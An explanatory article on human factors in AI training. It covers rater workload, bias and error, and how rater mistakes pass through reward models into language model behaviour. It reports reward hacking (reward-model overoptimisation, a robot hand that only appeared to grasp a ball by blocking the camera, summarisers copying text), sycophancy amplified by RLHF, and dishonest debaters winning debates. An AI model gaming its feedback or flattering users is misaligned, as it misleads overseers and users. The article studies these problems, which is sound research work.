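# Human factors research in the training, fine-tuning and evaluation of AI models

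## What is human factors research, and where do human judgements enter training?

Human factors research, or ergonomics, is the study of how people perform within a system of work. It developed around aircraft, power stations and hospitals, and its practitioners use what they learn to fit tasks, tools and organisations to human abilities and limits. AI development is also a system of work. People write example answers, compare outputs, mark harmful text, build tests and judge finished models, and developers turn those judgements into training data and into claims about what a model can do. Researchers use "annotator", "labeler" and "rater" interchangeably for a person who labels, scores, ranks or compares model outputs.

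The central claim of human factors research is that error usually comes from the task, the tool and the organisation as well as from the person who commits it. The standard example comes from the Second World War, when pilots of the American B-17 bomber kept mistakenly retracting the wheels instead of the wing flaps after landing. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls looked alike and sat side by side. He put a small wheel on the wheel control and a wedge on the flap control, and by the usual account the accidents stopped even though the pilots were the same.

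James Reason, a British psychologist, later gave this way of thinking its best-known vocabulary. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, summarise his distinction between causes in the person, such as a distracted or anxious state of mind, and latent conditions in the system, such as a confusing display or a missing check. Nobody can predict when a particular person will err, but an organisation can find and remove a latent condition beforehand. The same review reports that studies blame human failure for between 50% and 90% of accidents, depending on the industry, but cautions against reading much into the figure because the label "human error" tends to hide how the system failed. At Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, the operators erred while using a control panel with unclear signals.

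Raters also complain of latent conditions. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, relaying interviews by the *Guardian*, quotes an AI worker on vague instructions, minimal training and unrealistic time limits. A human factors researcher would check for such conditions before blaming a batch of bad labels on careless raters, though a few interviews cannot show how common the conditions are.

### Some ideas from the study of human performance

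Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to the person's available capacity. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people to rate it. In the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, a person who has just finished a task rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed the pace felt), performance (how well the person thinks it went), effort and frustration. In the original version, the person also compares the scales in all fifteen possible pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. The number of times a scale is picked becomes its weight in the overall average, though many researchers now skip the weighting. *AIANO* (2026), a paper on a tool for AI-augmented annotation, cites the index. The index records how a task felt, and two raters who report the same load can produce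 labels of very different quality, so a study of how workload relates to error has to measure both.

The vigilance decrement is people's tendency to miss more rare signals the longer they monitor for them. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s, after radar operators were found to miss targets late in their watches. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported the rare double steps, missing more of them after the first half hour. People who review AI outputs for safety can face a similar task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, points out in its research agenda *Cognitive Science* that a person auditing an AI system may see data that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch the rare failure.

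Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself. A rater may accept a label that an AI model has filled in, or skip a passage because screening software did not flag it. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes a controlled study in which suggested labels did not make crowdworkers faster, but made them more confident and moved their answers closer to the model's.

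Reason also sorted errors by which mental step failed. In a slip, the rater intends the right action but carries out the wrong one, such as deciding that answer A is better and clicking B. In a lapse, the rater's memory fails, and they forget to check one of the instructions, for example. In a mistake, the rater acts as planned but the plan is wrong, perhaps because they wrongly believe that the guidelines favour longer answers. (Xiao and colleagues group lapses with failures of planning, but Reason put them with failures of execution.) These errors need different remedies. A better button layout may prevent slips and a checklist may prevent lapses, but neither will help a rater who has misread the guidelines. Slips that are equally likely to favour either answer are also close to random error, which averages out over many labels, whereas a misreading shared by raters is systematic error,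 which biases the labels in the same direction no matter how many are collected.

Signal detection theory is used to analyse tasks in which a person must spot something, such as harmful content. The rater can flag a harmful item (a hit), fail to flag it (a miss), flag a harmless item (a false alarm) or correctly let a harmless item pass. The theory measures the rater's ability to distinguish harmful from harmless items separately from their willingness to flag items. The usual measure of that ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of harmful items flagged, F is the share of harmless items flagged, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve.

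Suppose two raters each read 1,000 answers, of which 20 are harmful. One flags 15 of the harmful answers and 49 of the harmless ones. The other flags 10 of each. Both have a d′ of about 2.3, which means they are equally good at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. The first catches more harmful answers and the second raises fewer false alarms only because they differ in how readily they flag an answer. Retraining the second rater to recognise harm would waste money if that rater flagged less because an instruction made false alarms sound worse than misses.

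### Where people judge in the making of a language model

A language model begins as a network that learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. Engineers already exercise judgement at this stage when they choose the sources, write the filters and decide what counts as junk. The later stages depend on people more visibly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes these stages for InstructGPT, the model that OpenAI made from GPT-3. They are still the simplest outline of the process, although InstructGPT itself is now obsolete.

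OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test. At first the contractors wrote the prompts themselves, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 prompts that looked like instructions. Later most prompts came from customers, and the researchers capped them at 200 per user and removed personal details from the training set. Each of these choices affected what the model was trained on. Of the prompts that raters later used for comparisons, 45.6% were for text generation and only 3.5% for classification.

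The contractors then wrote demonstrations, which are example answers for the network to imitate, and the first round of training used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. For about 33,000 other prompts, contractors ranked several outputs from best to worst. A preference label records which of two or more outputs a rater judged better. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly raters would score an output. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the training algorithm adjusted it towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. These prompts had no human labels, so the raters influenced training on them only through the reward model.

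Developers have since added written principles and rubrics. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and compares answers using a list of principles written by people. A rubric is a scoring sheet for a task, with criteria that a person or another model checks one by one. Both methods still depend on human judgement, but more of it goes into writing the principles and criteria. Hindustan Times gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer and another fails it. If the rubric covers only factual accuracy, every person or AI model that follows it will pass the answer. A bad criterion can therefore distort every score that depends on it, while a bad preference label affects only one comparison.

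AI models also now do much of the labelling. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, observed that language models serve as annotators and judges in fields from medicine to social science, but that there is no standard procedure for deciding when using them in place of people is justified. The test they proposed requires a modest set of human-labelled items, so human judgement is still the standard for assessing the models even where it no longer supplies most of the data.

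Finally, people test the finished model. For InstructGPT, the main test again relied on contractors' judgements, this time on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The result shows how much a few tens of thousands of human judgements can improve a model. Because the same workforce had supplied the labels and graded the outputs, the researchers also asked a separate group of raters, who had produced no training data, and found about the same preference. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on the quirks of particular individuals, but weaker evidence against an error that both groups shared, for instance because they had similar instructions or a similar rating interface.

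Tests scored without a human rater still depend on earlier human work. To build *UI-Vision* (2025), a benchmark of how well models operate desktop software, the researchers hired a labelling company whose team of 70 included annotators, quality specialists and managers. The annotators devised tasks for 83 applications after a month-long pilot. Most of the annotators were in India and Latin America, and all had degrees in engineering, computing or related subjects. Raters in 2026 also come from quite different trades, including journalism, as the Reuters Institute describes in *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*.

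### One preference label, from screen to model

One of the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues printed asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A rater might see this prompt with, say, four answers and rank them. Four answers make six pairs, so the ranking yields six comparisons. Each comparison enters the training data as a prompt, a winner and a loser. The record doesn't include how sure the rater was, how long the choice took or why one answer won.

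The reward model gives each answer a single number, its score. The difference between two scores implies a probability that a rater would prefer the first answer:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 0.2 and answer B a score of 0.5, but the rater prefers A. The formula gives A a 43% chance of winning, so the label contradicts the reward model's prediction. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice. This pushes A's score up and B's down, in proportion to one minus that probability, which here is 0.57. If the reward model had already scored A two points higher than B, the probability would have been 88% and the push only 0.12. In this example, the label that contradicts the reward model pushes the scores nearly five times as hard as the one that confirms it. The size of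 the push is the same whether the rater noticed something important or clicked the wrong button.

The rater's choice between the two answers about careers changes parameters that the reward model uses for every prompt, so scores for other answers shift slightly too. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that learned from demonstrations. By then the rater's click is one of many thousands of small influences, and it affects answers that the rater never saw. Developers can also repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons of the improved model's outputs, and the click then affects which answers the next raters compare.

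### Who has argued for studying the people

Irving and Askell (2019) argued early on, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, that if developers teach AI systems human values by asking people questions, the quality of the answers is an empirical matter for psychology as much as for machine learning. They gave four reasons why a direct answer may be wrong: people have biases, they lack specialist knowledge, some questions need more thinking than a person can do, and for some questions the correct answer depends on the community concerned. Both were then at OpenAI, which advertised full-time jobs for social scientists alongside the paper.

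They proposed running experiments with people in all the roles. They were interested in debate, a training scheme in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The models of 2019 could not hold such a debate, so people would stand in for them. In one informal trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the debater who was lying. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected an easy misunderstanding. For the second debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout. This changed the task, as Chapanis had done with the levers, although the paper does not use the language of human factors.

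Language models can now argue at length, which removes the original reason for human trials, but the trials are still needed. AISI's agenda lists unsolved problems from such trials, including that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous wording or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. It treats the whole matter as a design problem, which is how a developer should combine judgements from raters with limited attention, biases and blind spots so that the model still turns out well. It proposes testing options such as weighting labels by the rater's confidence, letting raters confer before they decide, and giving them more time but collecting fewer labels.

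In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) called from within the discipline for human factors methods to be used in designing artificial general intelligence. They took the physicist Max Tegmark's fictional system "Prometheus" as their example, reviewed fifteen categories of method, and concluded that every category could contribute to the design of such a system, though some methods would need extending. Their argument concerns a hypothetical machine and offers little direct guidance on how to run a rating task. It also had little visible effect. Two years later, in *Managing the risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Salmon et al. (2023) wrote that there was little evidence that the discipline was influencing development programmes.

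The most recent of the three calls is also the closest to the rater's desk. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), a paper from AISI with Irving among its authors, argue that human judgement matters at every stage of alignment training and that its cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks in human supervision. Applied to the pipeline above, these come to roughly the following:

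- Biased and context-sensitive judgement: the same rater may rank the same two answers differently depending on what else is on the screen.
- Plural and contested values: two careful raters may disagree because they want different things from a model, and a single score hides this.
- Limited attention and throughput: models produce text far faster than people can read it, and people tire.
- Limited counterfactual reasoning: to judge an AI agent's action, a rater has to imagine what would have happened had it acted otherwise.
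- Expertise-limited verification: a rater who cannot tell whether a program works can only judge whether it looks as though it does.

Only the third of these is clearly something an ergonomist of Mackworth's generation would have studied. The others belong to the psychology of judgement, to political and moral theory, and to research on expertise. Much of the evidence about raters comes from such neighbouring fields and is not labelled human factors research. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a workshop at the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback signals measure. They point to decades of work on anchoring (the influence of a number seen beforehand) and on people's habit of stopping at the first acceptable option. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) uses a framework from survey methodology, the study of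 how questionnaires shape answers, to examine people who check labels that an AI model has proposed. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), a computer science paper, makes an ergonomic recommendation to keep every element of the labelling screen in a fixed place so that the annotator's eyes travel less.

Researchers at the workshop behind *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) named a lack of theory more often than any other barrier to work on human-AI collaboration. The paper suggests that this is partly because existing insights are spread across human-computer interaction, cognitive science and organisational psychology.

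## How does a rater's error become a model's behaviour?

The formula that turned two scores into a probability in the example about careers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. The model gives each answer a strength, and an answer's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If A has a strength of 7 and B has a strength of 3, A wins 70% of the time. A reward model's score is the logarithm of the strength, so the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) that one answer beats the other:

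score of A − score of B = log [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ]

A gap of zero between two scores means an even chance, and a gap of 0.85 means odds of 7 to 3. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps.

Engineers fit a reward model by finding the scores that make the collected labels most probable. If n raters compare A with B, k of them choose A, and the model predicts that A wins with probability P, the log-likelihood of their labels is k log P + (n − k) log(1 − P). Its slope with respect to the gap between the two scores is k − nP, which is zero when P equals k/n. The best-fitting gap therefore reproduces the raters' split, whatever the reason for it.

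Most pairs in a real dataset have only one label, so the network relies on what the winning answers have in common. If the winners in thousands of pairs tend to be polite, the network will also give polite answers to new prompts higher scores. An error that raters share spreads to new prompts in the same way.

### Random and systematic error in one comparison

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, as if raters sometimes clicked the wrong button, A keeps four fifths of its 70% and gains one fifth of B's 30%, which gives 62%. The score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but A still ranks above B, as it would at any rate of random flipping below 50%. However, a developer needs about three times as many labels to establish that order with the same confidence.

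Suppose instead that nobody misclicks, but the raters give B a bonus of 1.0 log-odds for a surface feature (the next section covers which features raters favour). The gap becomes 0.85 − 1.0 = −0.15, and raters choose A only 46% of the time. Collecting more labels now makes the wrong result more likely. B wins the majority about 78% of the time with 101 labels, and more than 99% of the time with 1,001.

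The bonus would reverse the order of this pair only if about 84% of raters gave it. If half of them did, A would still win 58% of comparisons. A smaller share of raters can reverse pairs that are closer in quality, and even when the order doesn't change, the reward model still scores responses with the feature somewhat higher.

Experiments with artificial noise suggest that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers trained reward models on graded preferences and replaced some of the labels with arbitrary ones. The model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with a quarter of the labels corrupted, and 0.757 with half corrupted. It fell to 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, only when every label was arbitrary.

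*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The benefit of extra labels still followed the same form of curve, with a slightly looser fit. This noise was milder than the flips in the example above because it mostly affected pairs of answers close in quality, where a wrong label does little harm.

### Why optimisation enlarges a shared error

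Researchers call the language model that reinforcement learning adjusts the "policy". Given the reward for high scores and the penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal policy has an exact formula:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is the optimisation pressure, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. Training multiplies the odds between any two answers by e^(β × gap), so the policy magnifies a gap that was small among the raters.

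*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses this formula to trace a modest bias through training. Suppose some condition of the raters' work shifts their preference by 15 percentage points in 20% of the labels. A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47, which moves the reward gap by 0.12. At β = 10, this multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 3.3. The inputs are illustrative, and the paper has no data from raters, but the arithmetic holds wherever a shift of that size exists.

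The same calculation extends the example of A and B, assuming the original model was equally likely to write either answer and β is again 10.

| | Labels favouring A | Score gap | Policy writes A rather than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | 70% | 0.85 | over 99.9% |
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 62% | 0.49 | 99.3% |
| Bonus of 1.0 for B's surface feature | 46% | −0.15 | 18% |

After optimisation, the random flips have almost no effect. The bonus left raters nearly evenly divided, but the resulting policy writes the worse answer more than four times out of five.

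A real policy can also write answers that no rater compared. If the reward model overvalues a feature, training tends to find answers with more of that feature than any in the training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their GPT-3 family models are long obsolete, but later researchers have kept the experimental design. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised against the smaller models, and then scored the results with the large one, whose "gold" score they treated as the truth.

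As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. For this method the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants and d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the original model. The curve peaks at d = a/2b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

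Independent noise could not have caused the fall. If a reward model's score were true quality plus bell-shaped noise unrelated to quality, choosing answers by score would always improve quality on average, though by less than the scores rose. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, however long they get. The policy would then lengthen its answers past the point where length helps. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments.

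The gold model's score settled every comparison in this experiment, so the labels contained no mistakes. Even perfect raters would therefore leave a reward model with flaws that optimisation can exploit. More data and fresh comparisons of the policy's new outputs both reduce those flaws. Neither would remove a bonus that raters award, because they would award it in the new comparisons too.

Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how the number of labels limits the gain. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted divergence from the original model and M is the number of comparisons. Pushing K far beyond log M therefore risks over-optimisation without further gain. Their experiments varied M from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises the square root of log M by only 40%. The exact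 curve is less certain than the diminishing returns, because a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. Their labels came from a large reward model rather than people, so the results show how quickly a policy can approach what the labeller rewards, even if the labeller is wrong.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference labels, but this does not avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that a curve from Gao and colleagues also fitted results from these methods. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

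### When does an unwanted behaviour become more common?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and they study the case in which a prompt reveals a false belief. Let g equal 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the answer's reward. For the ideal policy described above, the change in the rate of endorsement is

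new rate − old rate = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

where the covariance and the average both run over answers that the original model would write. The derivation is short. The new rate is the old model's average of g × e^(βr) divided by its average of e^(βr), and subtracting the old rate leaves the covariance on top. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance decides the outcome. In words, training makes agreement with false beliefs more common exactly when, among the original model's own answers, agreement tends to go with high (exponentiated) reward.

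Under light optimisation, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with a false belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Under heavy optimisation, the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with extreme rewards can raise sycophancy even if correcting answers score better on average. The change is also limited if the original model almost never endorses the false belief, because there is little agreement for training to amplify.

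Shapira and colleagues then take the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, and average them over every such pair. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, agreeing answers get a higher mean reward than correcting ones when this average is positive, and a lower one when it is negative.

Because the average is over log-odds, counting the pairs in which raters favour the agreeing answer can give the wrong prediction. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth pair, where that answer is dangerous. The average log-odds is slightly negative (about −0.09), so light optimisation would reduce sycophancy, although an auditor who only counted wins would predict an increase because agreement wins in nine pairs out of ten.

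The researchers tested how often real reward models meet the condition by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, and public reward models scored them. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the theory predicts, increasing n in best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

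These reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, which counts against the idea that preference training always teaches flattery. The experiment did not trace the other cases to particular raters. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. A reward model may also have learned to favour agreement from its original training text as well as from its labels.

### Measuring what a reward model has learned

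Developers can look for unintended lessons before they train a policy. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project that were trained on the same data, except that one was also trained on this dataset.

GPT-4 Turbo tagged each text for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the training was meant to teach, and the other 17 were "spoiler" features such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then regressed reward on these tags, with a separate constant for each prompt. A feature's coefficient, which they call its "feature imprint", estimates how many points of reward the feature adds when the other features stay the same. Training on the dataset raised the imprint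 of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Both changes were in the intended direction, but the trained reward model still gave eloquence a sizeable reward.

Their other main measure, "alignment resistance", is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the human rejected. It fell from 43% before training to 26% after. On 8% of all pairs, which are included in the 26%, the model agreed with the humans before training but disagreed afterwards.

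Some of the disagreement counted as alignment resistance probably comes from bad or arbitrary labels, so alignment resistance isn't simply the reward model's error rate. GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. When it did see one, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs where both reward models had agreed with that label, but in only 34% of those where both had disagreed. The reward models may have learned a sound general rule, which would lead them to contradict labels that break it. But they may also share a bias with GPT-4 Turbo, and these figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

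In a further test, the researchers had another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewriting made the preferred answer sound less positive, the odds that the reward model would contradict a human label it had previously matched rose by 13%. The effect is small, but it comes from changing the tone of answers whose helpfulness and harmlessness tags stayed the same, so it is better evidence that a spoiler influenced the reward model than a correlation across different answers.

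### The rater as a channel of limited capacity

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), by Cao, an independent researcher, argues more abstractly that some error will remain however many labels a developer buys. It models feedback as a message that passes through two stages. What a person wants becomes an internal judgement, which then becomes a recorded label. Each stage can carry only so much information, and the one that carries less limits how much gets through. For example, a rater may understand exactly what is wrong with both answers but be able to record only "A" or "B".

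The argument uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory about how often a receiver must guess wrongly when a message is too long for the channel. If a person might want any of N distinct things, and the feedback carries C bits about which one, then

average loss ≥ L × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ N)

where L is the least that acting on the wrong target can cost. With 1,024 possible targets, which take 10 bits to specify, and feedback that carries 4 bits, the average loss is at least half of L. With about a million possible targets (20 bits) it is at least three quarters. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot cross this limit, and that once a model has absorbed the useful signal, further optimisation fits the quirks of the feedback instead.

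The inequality is sound, but its relevance depends on how well Cao's set-up matches real training. In that set-up, each example has its own target, and the learner acts on one piece of feedback about it. In preference training, thousands of labels may reflect the same underlying values. Independent labels about one target can together provide far more than 4 bits, and the lower limit would then drop. The limit would remain if every label lost the same information, for instance because no rater could check whether the code in an answer worked. The argument is therefore most convincing for errors that raters share, and it does not show that ordinary noise sets a permanent limit.

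Several of its quantities are also unmeasured. Nobody has estimated the capacity C for raters doing preference work, and Cao lists measuring it as future work. Researchers have not agreed on how many distinct things people might want from a model. The link between choosing the wrong target and suffering a definite loss needs checking for each task. Besides the lower limit on the loss, Cao gives an upper limit, which contains a further unmeasured term for what the training algorithm absorbs from the labels beyond the raters' real aims. Cao's model also assumes that examples are independent and that the channel has no memory, so one judgement cannot influence the next. A tired rater, or one who compares each answer with the previous one, would violate that assumption.

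### Why held-out labels miss a shared error

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons kept out of training. This check can detect a model that has memorised its training labels or failed to learn the pattern in the raters' choices. It cannot reveal an error that the raters share, because the same raters also labelled the test comparisons and made the same error there.

In the example of A and B, a reward model that correctly ranks A higher would match 46% of the biased test labels, and one that wrongly ranks B higher would match 54%. A developer who kept the higher-scoring model would keep the wrong one, and a larger test set would only make that choice seem better supported. Alignment resistance has the same weakness, since Revel and colleagues treat the human label as the truth. Gao and colleagues also state that their experiment does not capture the gap between what people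 label and what they intend.

Researchers can find an error that raters share only by using evidence that does not depend on the same judgement. Shapira and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could tell that a reward model was favouring a falsehood without asking any rater. The rewriting test in SEAL provides some of this evidence by changing the tone while keeping the meaning fixed. A new group of raters, like the one that checked InstructGPT, helps only if its members do not share the error.

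Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which researchers used human comparisons to train a robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned only to appear to grasp it, by placing itself between the ball and the camera. Another hundred raters watching through that camera would probably have approved too, but someone looking from the side would have seen the gap between the hand and the ball.

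## What do raters reward when they are asked to reward quality?

Raters who compare pieces of text can usually check them more thoroughly than someone watching a robot hand through one camera, but checking takes time. A rater has to read the whole article to find out whether a summary is accurate, and has to run a program on difficult inputs to find out whether it works. But they can see almost at once whether an answer is long, fluent, confident or agreeable. Experiments on quite different features have found that when quality is hard to check, people judge by features they can see easily. Psychologists call this attribute substitution, a term that Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick introduced in 2002 for answering an easier question in place of the one asked.

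Judging answers by style is tempting because it often works. Suppose a rater who checks two answers for five minutes picks the better one 95% of the time, while a rater who goes by style takes thirty seconds and is right 75% of the time. A developer could collect ten quick labels in the same five minutes. If the quick raters' mistakes were independent, the majority of the ten would also be right about 95% of the time. But raters who all go by style make mistakes on the same pairs, the ones in which the worse answer has the better style, so their majority is still right only 75% of the time.

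### Summaries that copied the article

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters hired through Scale AI, a labelling company, picked the best of four summaries at a time, and the researchers trained a reward model on about 60,000 labels for each task. The researchers wanted summaries that put the source into new words, but the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

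Raters preferred the trained model's copies to summaries written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. A trivial method that returns the first three sentences of the source did even better, beating the trained model 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

One explanation is that the raters followed their instructions, which were to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy and did not mention copying. A sentence copied from an article usually represents it accurately. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, the copying model was accurate in 26 and 29 of them, respectively. A model that had first learned from human-written summaries paraphrased more and was accurate in only 11 and 20.

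This doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking mainly for copying, because that is a fast way to confirm that a summary is accurate. They described the result as a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the raters evaluated.

The shortcut was hard to catch, partly because labels went into training continuously. By the time a quality check identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's choices. The task also left a lot of room for honest disagreement, so a rater who took a shortcut didn't stand out much. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four Reddit summaries only about 60% of the time, and with the hired raters 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

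OpenAI researchers returned to the task in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), with a large new set of comparisons that they describe as high-quality. Their models' summaries also beat human-written ones, but length was confounded with quality. In *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) reviewed both projects using methods from psychology. They suggest that raters may have considered how complete a summary was but not how well it condensed the text, and they would add the second criterion to the instructions.

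### Confident answers and missed errors

A single quality score doesn't show which faults the rater noticed. To find out, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 texts for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, refusal to answer and factual mistakes. A different group scored the same texts overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals, which are easy to see, lowered it most. Factual errors, which take work to find, and statements that misrepresented the source material lowered it much less.

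Careless raters were not the main cause. The researchers had planted some texts that answered a different prompt, and raters scored these below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time. The planted texts also showed a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgements of separate qualities. Raters reported more factual errors in the off-topic texts, even though being off topic doesn't make a text less accurate and the researchers had told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

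In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make language models write either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates. Compared with these checks, crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, and they missed more when the text was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

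The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their checks are not strictly unbiased. Still, the experiment changed the tone deliberately, which makes it better evidence than the correlation of 0.68 that they found between how assertive a text sounded and its quality score, since good answers may simply tend to be confident. The experiment also suggests that developers may not solve the problem by replacing one overall score with separate criteria, because tone influenced these crowdworkers even when they were asked directly about factual accuracy.

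Hosking and colleagues also looked for the effect of such preferences on a finished model. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's models with similar quality scores. They call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

### How a slight preference for length grows

Longer answers often contain more information, so a rater who prefers them is not necessarily making a mistake. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from RLHF was due to length alone. They used three public preference datasets. In WebGPT, human raters compared answers to general questions. In Stack, answers to technical questions were ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model was instructed to write both a better and a worse reply in each conversation. They trained a reward model on each dataset and then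 a language model against each reward model.

To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers sorted the outputs by length into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word). If training improves something other than length, rewards should rise among outputs in the same band. If it only makes outputs longer, they should move into the longer bands, where rewards were already higher.

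| Preference set | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Share of reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% | 53% |
| RLCD | Language model | 63.1% | 27% |

The human raters had the weakest preference for length, but training on their labels produced the greatest dependence on it. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and this growth accounted for almost all of the gain in reward.

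Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason in how the reward models learned. On most training pairs, the reward model gave the two answers nearly the same score even after several passes through the data. The pairs it predicted confidently were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs in which the shorter answer had won. A network can detect length much more easily than quality, so training can turn a slight preference for longer answers in the labels into a strong one in the reward model. Optimising against the reward model then increases the bias further, as with the surface feature in the A and B example.

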